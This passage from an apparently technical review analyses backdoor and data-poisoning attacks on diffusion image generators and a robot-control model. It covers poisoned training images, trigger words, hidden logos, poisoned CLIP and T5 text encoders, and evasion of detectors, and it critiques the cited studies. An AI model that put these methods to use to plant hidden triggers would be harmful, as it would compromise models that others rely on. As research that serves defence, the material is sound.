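All of these attacks were developed on U-Nets, and none of the experiments described here included a diffusion transformer. Rickrolling the Artist, BadT2I and IBA were first developed on early versions of Stable Diffusion, and the reruns of EvilEdit and the personalisation attack used versions 1.4 and 1.5. The newest model attacked is SDXL, which SemBD targets, and its denoiser is also a U-Net.

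The work of 2022 and 2023 could not have used Stable Diffusion 3, which did not exist yet. The omission is harder to justify in the later papers *UIBDiffusion*, IBA and SemBD, which all cite the paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3 but use only older models. Zhai and colleagues write that BadT2I would work on any other conditional diffusion model. This is plausible because their loss does not depend on the denoiser's architecture, but they tested the attack only on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

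## Can poisoned training images alone plant a backdoor?

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker trained or edited the model and then had to get somebody to use it. An attacker who only poisons data relies on the victim to train the model.

An attacker who can only poison the training data is weaker because they control few of the choices that made the earlier attacks work. They cannot add a loss term that protects clean prompts, as *Rickrolling the Artist* does. They cannot set the number of training steps, so the victim may stop before the model has learned the backdoor. They also cannot decide which weights change, so if the victim freezes the text encoder, the denoiser has to learn the backdoor. They may never see the trained model, in which case they cannot measure the ASR and adjust the attack as an attacker who trains the model can.

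Poisoning only the training images has some advantages for an attacker, though. One poisoned dataset can affect every model trained on it, and victims have little reason to distrust models they trained themselves.

### Ten images can be 10% or 0.001%

Ten poisoned images make up 10% of a fine-tuning set of 100 images, 1% of a set of 1,000, and 0.001% of a set of one million. An attacker would need 100,000 poisoned images to make up 10% of the million-image set.

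"Only ten images" and "only 1%" are different claims, and a paper can make an attack look easy by reporting whichever sounds smaller. The number of poisoned images shows how much work the attacker has to do. The poisoning rate is a better guide to the effect on the model, because the clean images train it towards normal behaviour. Both figures matter most when an outsider supplies part of someone else's dataset, since an attacker who assembles the whole set and trains the model can choose any rate.

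### Low poisoning rates with control of training

Many attacks called poisoning assume this second kind of attacker. *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) lists five earlier attacks on diffusion models, including BadT2I, all of which change the training objective as well as the data. It lists BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion as also changing the sampling process. For VillanDiffusion, this presumably refers to the marked starting noise, since the attack works with ordinary samplers.

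A more recent case is the attack that Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, designed for very low poisoning rates. Its trigger is a pattern in the starting noise, as in VillanDiffusion, but Truong and Le compute the pattern before they plant the backdoor. They look for a pattern $\delta$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\lVert\,\hat\alpha(t)\,y+\hat\beta(t)\,\epsilon-M(\epsilon+\delta,t)\,\big\rVert^2.$$

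The first two terms are the target image $y$ at the noise level of timestep $t$. The term $M(\epsilon+\delta,t)$ is what the clean model has produced from the marked noise by that timestep. A good pattern steers the clean model towards the target even before the backdoor training, which then has less to change. Two further limits keep the pattern faint and confine it to a fifth of the noise values, to make it harder for detectors to reconstruct.

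On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 68% with 0.2% of the data poisoned (about 100 of the 50,000 training images), 93% with 1% and 98% with 5%. In the same experiment, VillanDiffusion reached 38% and UIBDiffusion 16% with 5% poisoned. Han and colleagues had reported 100% for UIBDiffusion at that rate, so the comparison depends heavily on who runs it. The main experiments used U-Net-era models without text prompts, including a latent diffusion model for faces.

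Truong and Le justify the low poisoning rate by saying that attackers can usually poison only a small fraction of the training data. But their own attacker fine-tunes the model using VillanDiffusion's altered noising process and then publishes it, so they could just as easily poison half of the set. The low rate may still help this attacker because it leaves more clean data to preserve the model's ordinary output, and the optimised trigger also shortens training. However, the result doesn't show that someone could plant this backdoor just by adding 100 poisoned pictures to a dataset. Ordinary training never adds the trigger to the noise, so the model would not learn to respond to it.

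### Ten crafted samples in a set of thirteen

*Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack success rate (ASR) of over 90% with only ten poisoned samples. The triggers are ordinary words in ordinary prompts, such as "hand" in "an image of a banana and a hand". The attacker can choose any picture as the target.

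This is difficult because the model has already been trained on many pictures of hands and strongly associates the word with them. The CLIP similarity between the banana prompt and one of the targets was only 0.195, compared with 0.337 for a clean prompt and its matching picture. Dai and colleagues therefore change the target's pixels, so slightly that people hardly notice, until the similarity reaches 0.814. They make ten such versions and fine-tune the model on them.

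Each fine-tuning set had ten poisoned pairs and three clean ones, a poisoning rate of 77%. Dai and colleagues criticise an earlier attack for needing a rate of 5%, because modern training sets contain millions or billions of samples, but their own rate is about fifteen times as high. The attacker also fine-tunes the model, using a loss that adds the average error on poisoned pairs to the average error on clean pairs.

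Both parts of that loss are the ordinary denoising error, so this attack is closer to pure data poisoning than TooBad is. A victim who fine-tuned on the same thirteen pairs might well end up with the same backdoor, but would have to overlook that ten of the pictures are nearly identical and unrelated to their captions. These fine-tuning sets do not show what ten such pictures would do among a thousand normal ones.

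Dai and colleagues tested the attack on FLUX.1, a transformer, as well as on two U-Net models. They used three kinds of target and three trigger words for each.

| Target | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (U-Net) | SDXL (U-Net) | FLUX.1 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chessboard | 90–100% | 80–100% | 70% |
| Plain yellow | 60–70% | 40–70% | 50–60% |

The claimed success rate of over 90% holds on all three models only for detailed pictures. These are also the easiest targets, since even without the pixel changes, the attack on FLUX.1 succeeded 60–70% of the time with detailed pictures but never with the chessboard.

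These numbers are rough because each comes from only ten generated images, and seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%. An image counts as a success if its CLIP similarity to the target is higher than its similarity to a clean model's picture, which doesn't require a close copy. On the chessboard, FLUX.1 had 21 successes in 30 images across the three trigger words, compared with 29 and 27 for the U-Net models. The transformer architecture could explain the difference, but FLUX.1 may also have needed more training, since it is by far the largest of the three models and Dai and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning strengthens the attack.

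### A patch and a wrong caption

Pan and colleagues asked whether an attacker could plant a backdoor by altering only the training data, without changing the loss or the sampling. Their method, also known as BiBadDiff, adapts BadNets, the classic attack on image classifiers, which adds a small patch to some training images and gives them a wrong label. For a diffusion model, they use a wrong caption instead of a wrong label.

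The main experiments used Stable Diffusion, which has a U-Net, and ImageNette, a set of photographs from ten classes. Pan and colleagues added a patch to pictures from nine of the classes and captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck". The photographs of real garbage trucks kept their caption and had no patch. The researchers then trained the model with the ordinary loss and used it to generate 1,000 images of garbage trucks.

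When 10% of the whole training set was poisoned, 54% of the images generated from the garbage truck prompt showed the patch and something other than a garbage truck. Another 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the patch, and 26.1% were normal. On other prompts, the model performed as well as a clean one, with an FID of 22.88 compared with 22.91. Poisoned data can therefore redirect a prompt without changes to the training procedure.

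The 10% understates how much of the relevant training data was poisoned. If the ten classes are about equally large, real garbage trucks also make up about 10% of the set, so about half the training pictures captioned "A photo of a garbage truck" were poisoned. The model produced wrong objects about as often as they appeared with that caption in training. The 19.4% is more surprising, because no training picture showed a garbage truck with a patch. The model had learned to associate the patch with the caption and added it to pictures of trucks too.

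Pan and colleagues call this trigger amplification, because the patch appears more often in the generated pictures than in the training pictures with the same caption. The amplification grew when they raised the guidance weight, a setting that makes the model follow the prompt more strictly. The type of damage also depended on the poisoning rate. At 1%, most patched pictures still showed the right object, but from about 5% upwards, most showed the wrong one. By the arithmetic above, these rates correspond to about 9% and 33% of the pictures with the target caption.

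Unlike the rest of the literature on image generators, Pan and colleagues use "trigger" to mean the patch that appears in the output. The caption, an everyday phrase, is the input that activates the behaviour. The backdoor is poorly hidden, because anyone who asks for a garbage truck will see that something is wrong. To hide it better, an attacker would need a phrase that few people type, but the attack would then reach fewer people.

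Amplification can also help the defender. Pan and colleagues ran detectors made for poisoned classifier data on both the training set and the images the model generated. For one patch at a poisoning rate of 5%, the STRIP detector's AUROC was 87% on the training set and 99% on the generated images. In some other settings the gain was below one percentage point. The defender also has to train the model on the poisoned data before using this method.

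### Logos that appear without being asked for

*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) changes the training images but not their captions. The attacker wants a company's logo to appear in as many generated images as possible. Hobbyists who personalise models know that a model reproduces a background or object that recurs in the training images even when no caption mentions it, and the attack relies on this effect.

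A logo pasted at random would be easy to spot. Jang and colleagues therefore train an image generator to reproduce the logo, then use it to add the logo to each picture through small edits. They locate the logo and redraw only that region in the picture's style. People rarely flagged the results as manipulated, and GPT-4o flagged them only slightly more often than the originals when given one picture at a time. When given several pictures together, it could find the repeated logo.

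They then fine-tuned SDXL on two poisoned sets, one of general high-quality pictures made with Midjourney and one of tarot cards, a set people use to teach a model a style. They measured the logo inclusion rate, the share of images generated from new prompts in which a detector finds the logo. They also tried two versions with a text trigger. In one, they added "4K, high quality" to the captions of the poisoned pictures, and in the other, they put the logo only on backpacks. The following results are for the Midjourney set.

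| Poisoned share of the set | No trigger | "4K, high quality" | "backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0% | – | – |

Without a trigger, the attack needs a very large share of the data. At 100%, the attacker supplies the entire dataset, which is conceivable for a small style collection that one person uploads, but not for one with many contributors. The tarot results were similar, at 14%, 21% and 40%.

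Poisoning 5% of the data with a trigger had as much effect as poisoning 100% without one. As with the garbage trucks, the likely reason is that few clean images share the trigger phrase, so a small share of the whole dataset can be a large share of the images that teach the model that phrase. Only the versions with a trigger are backdoors by the definition used here, because without one the logo appears on any prompt. They are also a realistic threat, because users type the triggers, "4K, high quality" and "backpack", on their own.

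Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment without a trigger on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on FLUX, whose denoiser is a transformer. When every training picture contained a logo, the logo appeared in 23.9% of FLUX's images after training on the Midjourney set and in 33.9% after training on the tarot set. The rates for Stable Diffusion 1.5 were 27.6% and 44.9%. Altered pictures alone can therefore change what a diffusion transformer generates. Jang and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank the models, since they differ in resolution as well as architecture.

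The length of training made a large difference. With 25% of the tarot set poisoned, the first logo appeared in SDXL's test images after 82 passes over the data on average, compared with 28 passes at 100%. On FLUX, with all tarot cards poisoned, the first logo appeared after 77 passes. A user who stops training earlier may never see the logo, and the attacker can't control when the user stops.

The logo can also spread beyond the original dataset. When Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on pictures generated by the first, the second model also drew the logo.

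### Ten images in a ControlNet's training set

A ControlNet is an add-on network that lets users guide a generator with a second image, such as an edge map, which shows only the outlines of a scene. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) put the trigger into this second image. They stamp a company logo on a photograph, compute its edge map, and pair the map with an unrelated pornographic or otherwise unsafe picture. They train the ControlNet on both these pairs and normal ones with the standard loss, while keeping Stable Diffusion's U-Net frozen.

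Each training set had 1,000 pictures, so a rate of 1% meant ten poisoned pairs. On ImageNet photographs, these produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 91% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 90% with Stable Diffusion 2. On celebrity portraits, the ASR was 64% and 98%, respectively.

For portraits on Stable Diffusion 2, the ASR fell from 98% at a 1% poisoning rate to 74% at 5%, then rose to 92% at 10%. More poison should not weaken the backdoor, and with 100 test images, chance in the testing alone cannot explain so large a drop. It probably reflects differences between training runs, in which case the values at 1% could also have been quite different.

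Lapid and Dubin say that their attacker takes no part in the training, but two details do not fit this. They stopped training once the ASR reached 100% on a validation set, which a victim who knows nothing of the trigger could not do. They also assume that people download finished ControlNets, in which case the attacker could have trained the network in any way they wanted. Still, nothing in the loss favours the backdoor, so the ten pairs seem to be mostly responsible for it.

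The trigger is fairly conspicuous, since the logo takes up 10% of the image, always in the same corner. Users can also set how strongly the ControlNet influences the picture, which gives them some accidental protection because the backdoor hardly ever activated below a weight of 0.4.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

None of these studies pretrained a large text-to-image model on poisoned data, and for several reasons, results from small training sets may not carry over.

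An attacker needs fewer poisoned images when the training set is small. Poisoning 1% of a set takes ten images if the set has 1,000, but ten million if it has one billion. Repetition makes the difference larger. If a user trains a model on a 100-image set 50 times, and ten of the images are poisoned, the model trains on poisoned images 500 times in total. If a developer trains a model once on a million images that include the same ten, it trains on poisoned images only ten times, with a great deal of clean data in between.

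Large scraped datasets also contain clean examples that contradict the poisoned ones. In the thirteen-sample sets of Dai and colleagues, no clean picture had the word "hand" in its caption, so nothing in the fine-tuning data reinforced the word's usual meaning. A scraped dataset has a huge number of captions with that word. Developers of large models may also filter their data, remove duplicates, or replace the captions with machine-written ones, which would delete a trigger phrase. After pretraining, they often train further on selected pictures, which could weaken any remaining backdoor.

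But pretraining is not necessarily safe either. The experiments on garbage trucks and on "4K, high quality" suggest that the poisoned share of a phrase matters more than the poisoned share of the whole set. Suppose an attacker places 1,000 pictures in a set of one billion (0.0001%), all with the same rare phrase in their captions. If only 1,000 clean captions contain the phrase, half of the training examples for it are poisoned. Pan and colleagues also found that poisoning duplicated pictures does more damage than poisoning random ones, and large scraped collections tend to contain duplicates. Whether such concentrated poisoning would still work in a model trained on a billion pictures is an open question.

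There is less evidence for diffusion transformers, even on fine-tuning. Two of the five studies tested FLUX, and none tested Stable Diffusion 3.5. The ten-sample attack gave FLUX.1 a backdoor with a text trigger, but the attacker controlled the training and the poisoning rate was 77%. Silent Branding changed FLUX through the data alone, but it used no trigger and put a logo in every picture. In practice, a data poisoner would need a trigger, a low poisoning rate and a victim who does the training, and neither experiment combined all three.

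## Which architectural changes could make an attack easier or harder?

Attackers changed what FLUX.1 draws in the experiments described so far, but the results don't show which parts of its design helped or hindered them. FLUX.1 differs from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in its attention, text encoders, block layout, training objective and size, and its fast version needs far fewer sampling steps. The clearest test would be to attack pairs of models that differ in only one of these respects. Esser and colleagues trained such models to compare image quality, but none of the attack studies above used this method to compare backdoors. For most of these changes, we can only infer the effect from how the models work.

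### Joint attention

EvilEdit can compute a backdoor directly because every cross-attention layer of the U-Net receives the same vector for the trigger at every step.

In Stable Diffusion 3, joint attention mixes image information into the text tokens, so from the second block onwards the trigger's vector also depends on the starting noise and the timestep. An attacker editing a later block would therefore have to fit the matrix to many versions of that vector, from different images and timesteps, instead of just one. Some of these versions may lie close to the vectors of ordinary words. EvilEdit's one-second solution has no direct counterpart in these blocks, so editing attacks should be harder there.

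It is unclear how much harder this makes an attack. SemBD already fits its matrices to a set of vectors, one for each paraphrase, and works well on U-Nets. The obstacle applies only to edits inside the transformer, since the vectors are still fixed when they leave the text encoders.

Attacks that train the denoiser don't need fixed vectors. BadT2I, for example, adjusts the weights until the model produces the attacker's intended output, however the text representations change inside the model. Joint attention might help such an attack, because a trigger can influence the image through the other text tokens as well as directly. The ten-image attack of Dai and colleagues is consistent with this view, since it used ordinary training to give FLUX.1 a backdoor with a text trigger. This evidence is indirect, because their U-Net models and FLUX.1 also differed in many other ways.

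PixArt-α would be the natural control case because it is a transformer whose T5 vectors stay the same in every block, so EvilEdit's equation applies to it unchanged. If the edit worked on PixArt-α but failed on Stable Diffusion 3, the use of a transformer could not by itself explain the failure. Joint attention would be the most likely cause, although the extra encoders and the flow objective would also need to be ruled out. None of the experiments described so far used PixArt-α.

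Joint attention could also make defence harder. T2IShield relies on cross-attention maps, as Wei and colleagues note, but Stable Diffusion 3 has no separate cross-attention. A defender could extract the part of the joint attention matrix where image tokens attend to text tokens, but those weights also depend on how much attention goes to the rest of the image, so a detection threshold set on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would probably not work for Stable Diffusion 3.

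### Several text encoders

If an attacker poisons one of several encoders, the others still encode the user's real prompt. For example, if only CLIP-L is poisoned, the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 3 might receive "bird" from CLIP-L and "dog" from the other two encoders. This could weaken the backdoor, so that the bird appears less often or looks partly like a dog.

Every encoder the attacker poisons must also be able to distinguish the trigger from other text. CLIP and T5 split text into tokens differently, so a rare character that is distinct in one may not be in the other. Ordinary words avoid this problem, but users can activate the backdoor by typing them accidentally.

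More text encoders give an attacker more components to tamper with. According to Chen and colleagues, HiDream-I1, another recent generator, has four, one more than Stable Diffusion 3. An attacker could poison any of $2^N-1$ combinations of $N$ encoders, or 3 for FLUX.1, 7 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 15 for HiDream-I1. A defender who wants to rule out encoder backdoors has to check every encoder, and also their combinations if a backdoor could work only when several encoders are poisoned together.

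Many generators share text encoders. CLIP-L is part of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, and the last two also share T5-XXL. A poisoned encoder made for one generator might therefore affect another, although the two may use its output differently.

The use of several text encoders is one of the few architectural changes that researchers have tested directly. On Stable Diffusion 3, Chen and colleagues found that the number of encoders an attacker must backdoor depends on the target. Replacing an object can take a single CLIP encoder, while replacing the whole prompt takes all three encoders. Leaving some encoders clean can therefore protect against some targets but not others. The attacker in these tests trained each encoder separately. Training them together might require fewer changes or hide the backdoor better, but this is speculation.

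### The pooled text vector

The pooled vector gives the prompt a second way into the image, one that does not go through attention. Each block of Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1 first normalises its activations and then rescales and shifts them:

$$h'=(1+s)\,\bar h+b.$$

Here $\bar h$ stands for the normalised activations, and the network computes $s$ and $b$ from the timestep and the pooled vector. A backdoor that changes the pooled vector therefore affects every block at every step, even if all the token vectors are clean.

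The pooled vector summarises the whole prompt and affects all positions in the same way. A backdoor that acts through it should therefore be better at changing the whole picture, for example to a watercolour style, than at changing one object in one place. Such a backdoor might also be harder to detect with a method that uses only attention maps, because they would show the vector's effects only indirectly.

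FLUX.1 is the better model for testing these ideas because its CLIP-L encoder supplies only the pooled vector. In Stable Diffusion 3, the two CLIP encoders also supply token vectors, so poisoning them changes both at once. Chen and colleagues report that an earlier attack called TWIST could turn a dog into a cat on FLUX by targeting a single encoder such as T5-XXL, so a clean pooled vector does not prevent this kind of attack. Poisoning CLIP-L while leaving T5-XXL clean would show what the pooled vector can do alone.

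### Uniform transformer blocks

*Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the U-Net's layers range from representing fine texture in the shallow layers to more abstract meaning in the deep ones. An attacker can exploit these differences, as BadBlocks does by changing only selected layers of the expanding path.

All the blocks in a diffusion transformer work at the same resolution, and there is no expanding path as in a U-Net. The blocks may still specialise during training, but their layout does not show which ones matter for a given target. An attacker who wants to change only a few blocks would have to find suitable ones by experiment, and so would a defender who wants to inspect or prune only a few. It is unclear whether this favours the attacker or the defender.

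A backdoor method tied to particular layers of a U-Net may need changes to work on a transformer, because a training technique called REPA needed changes to move the other way. REPA speeds up the training of diffusion transformers by making their inner features resemble those of an image-recognition model. According to Xu and colleagues, its U-Net version needed three adaptations, including a different choice of layer.

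Xu and colleagues also mention that U-Nets converge faster than diffusion transformers. If that holds for learning a backdoor, a transformer would need more training on poisoned data to reach the same attack success rate (ASR), which would be a small disadvantage for the attacker.

Fixed patches, such as a logo in a corner, may be easier to plant in a transformer. A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, while a transformer turns each small square of the latent into a token and encodes its position. In an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, each token covers 16 × 16 pixels, so a 128 × 128 logo in a corner always takes up the same 64 of the 4,096 tokens. However, patches were already BadT2I's most reliable target on a U-Net, so attacks may have little room to improve. The attacks on FLUX.1 described so far show that a model built from transformer blocks can learn unwanted content, but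 they don't test either of these ideas.

### Rectified flow and triggers in the noise

The training objective matters most for attacks that put the trigger in the starting noise. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) describes one such attack, BadDiffusion, designed for DDPM. The table shows the BadDiffusion formulas next to the simplest equivalent for rectified flow. The triggered path for rectified flow is derived here from the clean one and is not a published attack.

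| | DDPM with BadDiffusion | Rectified flow |
|---|---|---|
| Clean path | $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$ | $(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon$ |
| Triggered path | $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon+(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r$ | $(1-t)\,y+t\,\epsilon+t\,r$ |
| What the network learns on the clean path | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon-x_0$ |
| What it learns on the triggered path | $\epsilon+\dfrac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,r$ | $\epsilon-y+r$ |

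As before, $y$ is the target image and $r$ is a clean image with the trigger stamped on it. The number $\alpha_t$ is the share of the signal's variance that remains after noising step $t$. The product of these shares up to step $t$ is $\bar\alpha_t$, which falls from one to almost zero as $t$ increases.

In both columns, the trigger shifts the average of the noise from zero to $r$ at the noisy end, and the shift disappears at the clean end, but it changes differently in between. BadDiffusion gives the stamped image a weight of one minus the target's weight, while TrojDiff gives it the same weight as the noise. When target and noise both have a weight of 0.71 in DDPM, the stamped image's weight is 0.29 in BadDiffusion and 0.71 in TrojDiff. In rectified flow, the weights of target and noise always add up to one, so both rules give the stamped image the same weight, $t$.

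The straight-line version differs more from BadDiffusion in how much the trigger shifts the network's output. The earlier pixel has a value of −1 in the target and 0.8 in the stamped image, with a noise draw of 0.5. On the straight line, it starts at 1.3, passes 0.15 halfway and ends at −1. Its velocity is 0.5 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.3 at every point, compared with 1.5 for the same target and noise without the trigger. The trigger adds its full value of 0.8 to the output at every noise level. In BadDiffusion, it adds about half of that at the noisy end and almost nothing at the clean end.

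Some defences look for this shift. One of them, *Elijah* (2023), searches for the trigger in the change of distribution at the first denoising step, according to *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025). *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Elijah assumes the output contains half of the trigger. On the straight line used by rectified flow, the output would contain the whole trigger and also the negative of the target image, which the defender does not know. Elijah's formula would therefore be wrong for a rectified-flow model, even if the idea behind it still worked.

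Mo and colleagues' own defence, TERD, starts from a more general formula:

$$x_t=a(t)\,x_0+b(t)\,\epsilon+c(t)\,r.$$

The defender knows $a$ and $b$ from the ordinary process, but only the attacker knows $c$. Truong and Le use the same form for their attack and note that $a$ and $b$ depend on the type of model. To get around the unknown part, Mo and colleagues put the same candidate trigger into two different noise samples and subtract the network's outputs, which cancels the trigger's contribution. On the straight line, the target image cancels as well:

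$$(\epsilon_1-y+r)-(\epsilon_2-y+r)=\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2.$$

TERD's central step should therefore carry over to rectified flow. A defender would still have to replace the weights, the training target and the sampler, then find new detection thresholds. Only an experiment could show whether the adapted defence works, and Mo and colleagues tested several kinds of diffusion model but not rectified flow.

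Privacy research has already had to make a similar adjustment. Membership inference attacks test whether a particular image was in a model's training set. Rao and Moyer (2026) say in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* that the existing methods for diffusion models do not extend to flow matching, the family that includes rectified flow. They derived new test statistics from the flow objective and found that the signs of memorisation were strongest halfway between noise and image. At that point, a linear rule can predict little about the velocity from the noisy input, so the network relies more on what it has memorised about individual images.

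The versions of rectified flow that did best in Esser and colleagues' comparison concentrate training on the middle of the path. This could make a backdoor easier to plant if a model learns a fixed target image the same way it memorises a training picture. That link is speculative, and Rao and Moyer did not study backdoors.

### Rectified flow and triggers in the prompt

An attack with a text trigger does not use the stamped image $r$. The trigger changes the text vectors but not the path between image and noise. An attack on the text encoder does not involve the flow objective, and BadT2I's loss keeps the same form if the clean teacher and the model being trained both predict velocities. Rectified flow by itself should therefore make text triggers neither easier nor harder to plant, which is consistent with the ten-image attack on FLUX.1.

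The clearest evidence that a learned velocity field can carry a backdoor comes from *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack on π0, a model that controls a robot arm. Like an image generator that uses a velocity field, π0 starts from random noise and follows the field, but it produces a short sequence of movements, guided by camera images and a written instruction.

The trigger was something in the camera's view, such as an upside-down cup. An and colleagues trained the model to follow the ordinary velocity without the trigger and a malicious one with it:

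$$\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau,o^+,\tau)-(A^\ast-\epsilon)\rVert^2.$$

Here $A^\ast$ is the malicious movement, $o^+$ is the observation with the trigger, and $A^\tau$ is a mixture of $A^\ast$ and noise. The mixture goes from noise at $\tau = 0$ to the finished movement at $\tau = 1$, the reverse of the convention in Stable Diffusion 3. Another loss term keeps the speed of the malicious movement close to normal so that a simple speed check does not reveal it.

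With triggers of this kind, the ASR ranged from 57.8% to 100% across four groups of simulated tasks. An and colleagues count every failed task as a success for the attack, which somewhat inflates the lower figures because the clean model already failed 15% of the tasks in the hardest group. In the group where both kinds of trigger reached 100%, the clean model failed only about 4%. A cup that stood upright or lay on its side caused failure only about 10% of the time, so the model had learned to respond to the cup's position and not just its presence.

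An and colleagues achieved a 100% attack success rate by applying the backdoor loss to only the noisiest 40% of the path. The rate was 57.4% with the noisiest 20% and 23.9% with the noisiest 10%. An early change in direction was enough because the rest of the path continued from the wrong place. The same approach might work on an image generator, whose early steps largely determine the composition, but the robot experiments did not test this.

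FlowHijack is closer to a prompt-triggered attack than to BadDiffusion, because its trigger is in the observation that guides the model and the starting noise is ordinary. It therefore supports the argument that rectified flow does not prevent backdoors triggered through the conditioning input, but it provides no evidence about triggers in the noise.

### Model size and adapters

A larger model needs more memory to train. FLUX.1's 12 billion parameters take up 24 GB at two bytes each, and training needs further memory on top of that. BadT2I's whole training run on a U-Net needed 18.5 GB. Many attackers who could fully fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 therefore could not do the same with FLUX.1.

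Adapters remove much of this obstacle, and they become smaller relative to the matrices they modify as those matrices grow. A rank-4 adapter has 0.8% as many parameters as a square matrix with 1,000 rows, but only 0.2% as many as one with 4,000. The attacker still has to run the large model, but doesn't have to update or publish all of it.

Backdooring a generator through adapters works in practice, at least for some parts of the generator. Chen and colleagues backdoored the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 with adapters that contained at most about 0.2% of the encoders' parameters. An and colleagues also used adapters for FlowHijack, including in the part of π0 that computes the velocity. Neither experiment put an adapter into an image generator's denoiser, but together they make it plausible that such an attack would work.

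An adapter that users download separately is also easier to remove than a change to the full weights. Someone who suspects a backdoor can switch the adapter off and run the same prompt again. This advantage disappears if the attacker merges the adapter into the weights and publishes the whole model.

Size could also affect how well a model learns the backdoor, even when the attacker has enough resources to train it. A larger network may have more capacity to store the backdoor without damaging its ordinary behaviour. But it may also have learned stronger associations for common words, which would take more training to override. The weaker chessboard result on FLUX.1 fits the second possibility, but it comes from a single comparison between models that differ in much more than size. A proper test would use several sizes of the same architecture, trained on the same data.

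### Few-step sampling

The fast version of FLUX.1 needs only four steps because its developers distilled it, meaning they trained it to reach in a few steps what a slower model reaches in many. The effect of distillation on a backdoor depends on when the attacker plants it.

A backdoor in a model's denoiser may or may not survive when the model is distilled into a faster one. The faster model learns from the original's outputs, so it won't learn the backdoor from them if no prompt in the distillation data contains the trigger. But developers often start the faster model from the original's weights, which could preserve the backdoor. A backdoor in the text encoder should survive in either case, as long as the developers keep using the same encoder.

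An attacker can also start with a model that is already distilled. Ordinary fine-tuning may then damage its ability to produce good pictures in four steps, which users would notice. Preserving this ability requires more control over the training.

The closest evidence comes from consistency models, which learn to jump from any point on the denoising path straight to the clean image, so they need only one or a few steps. Mo and colleagues used VillanDiffusion's method to plant noise-triggered backdoors in such models, and TERD detected all of the backdoored models without a false alarm. Models that generate images in very few steps can therefore still have backdoors, and at least one defence can detect them. However, these models were not text-to-image transformers, and the experiment did not test triggers in the prompt.

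Using fewer sampling steps could reduce the computation some defences need but make others less effective. TERD's second stage runs a ten-step sampler in each of its 1,000 rounds, so it would need less computation on a four-step model. But a detector that tracks attention maps or intermediate images during generation would have data from only four steps.

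## What happens when the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are backdoored?

Two groups have planted backdoors in the text encoders of image generators that use a transformer denoiser. Chen and colleagues attacked the three encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in *Tuning Just Enough*, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked one of the two encoders of FLUX.1 in *TWIST*.

In both studies, the transformer itself stays clean. It receives altered text vectors and draws what they describe, just as the clean U-Net does in *Rickrolling the Artist*. The experiments therefore test whether a transformer generator follows a poisoned encoder, not whether an attacker could plant a backdoor in the transformer.

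### Seven combinations of three encoders

Chen and colleagues tried all seven combinations of Stable Diffusion 3's encoders. They trained each encoder separately with the losses from *Rickrolling the Artist*, and combined poisoned and clean encoders only when generating images. The trigger was always a Cyrillic "o".

For each kind of target, they looked for the smallest set of encoders, by parameter count, that worked as well as all three when poisoned.

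| Target | What the trigger produces | Smallest sufficient set | ASR with that set | ASR with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | One of five fixed scenes, such as a white teapot | CLIP-L, CLIP-G, T5-XXL | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Object | A cat, bird, cup, banana or sunglasses in place of a dog | CLIP-G | 100% | 100% |
| Style | A black-and-white photo, Van Gogh, pencil sketch or pixel art | CLIP-L, CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% |
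| Action | Holding, touching or kissing in place of pointing | CLIP-L, CLIP-G | 76% | 76% |

Poisoning any single encoder was not enough to replace the whole prompt. Poisoning both CLIP encoders gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 70%, and adding T5-XXL raised it to about 98%. Poisoning T5-XXL and just one CLIP encoder also worked well, so whether all three must be poisoned depends on how close a match is required.

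For objects, backdooring CLIP-G alone was enough. Backdooring CLIP-L alone must have worked less well, because CLIP-L is the smallest encoder and would otherwise have been the smallest sufficient set.

The attacks had little effect on the quality of clean pictures. The original model had an FID of 24.46, and the poisoned versions ranged from 24.34 to 26.04. For every kind of target, poisoning T5-XXL alone raised the FID more than poisoning either CLIP encoder alone.

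Chen and colleagues also report CLIP scores for clean prompts, which stayed close to the original model's 15.03. Stable Diffusion pictures that match their captions usually score about 30, so 15 is very low for an unmodified model. The measurement may have been flawed, in which case a stable score is weak evidence that the backdoored model still follows its prompts.

### How many pictures are behind these percentages?

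Chen and colleagues measured the ASR for whole prompts and styles using 50 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. If each caption produced one picture, an ASR of 70% would mean 35 of 50 pictures for a single target (95% confidence interval 56% to 81%), or 175 of 250 over all five scenes (64% to 75%). For an ASR of 98% over the same 250 pictures, the interval would be 95% to 99%. Chance in the testing therefore cannot explain the difference between poisoning two encoders and poisoning three.

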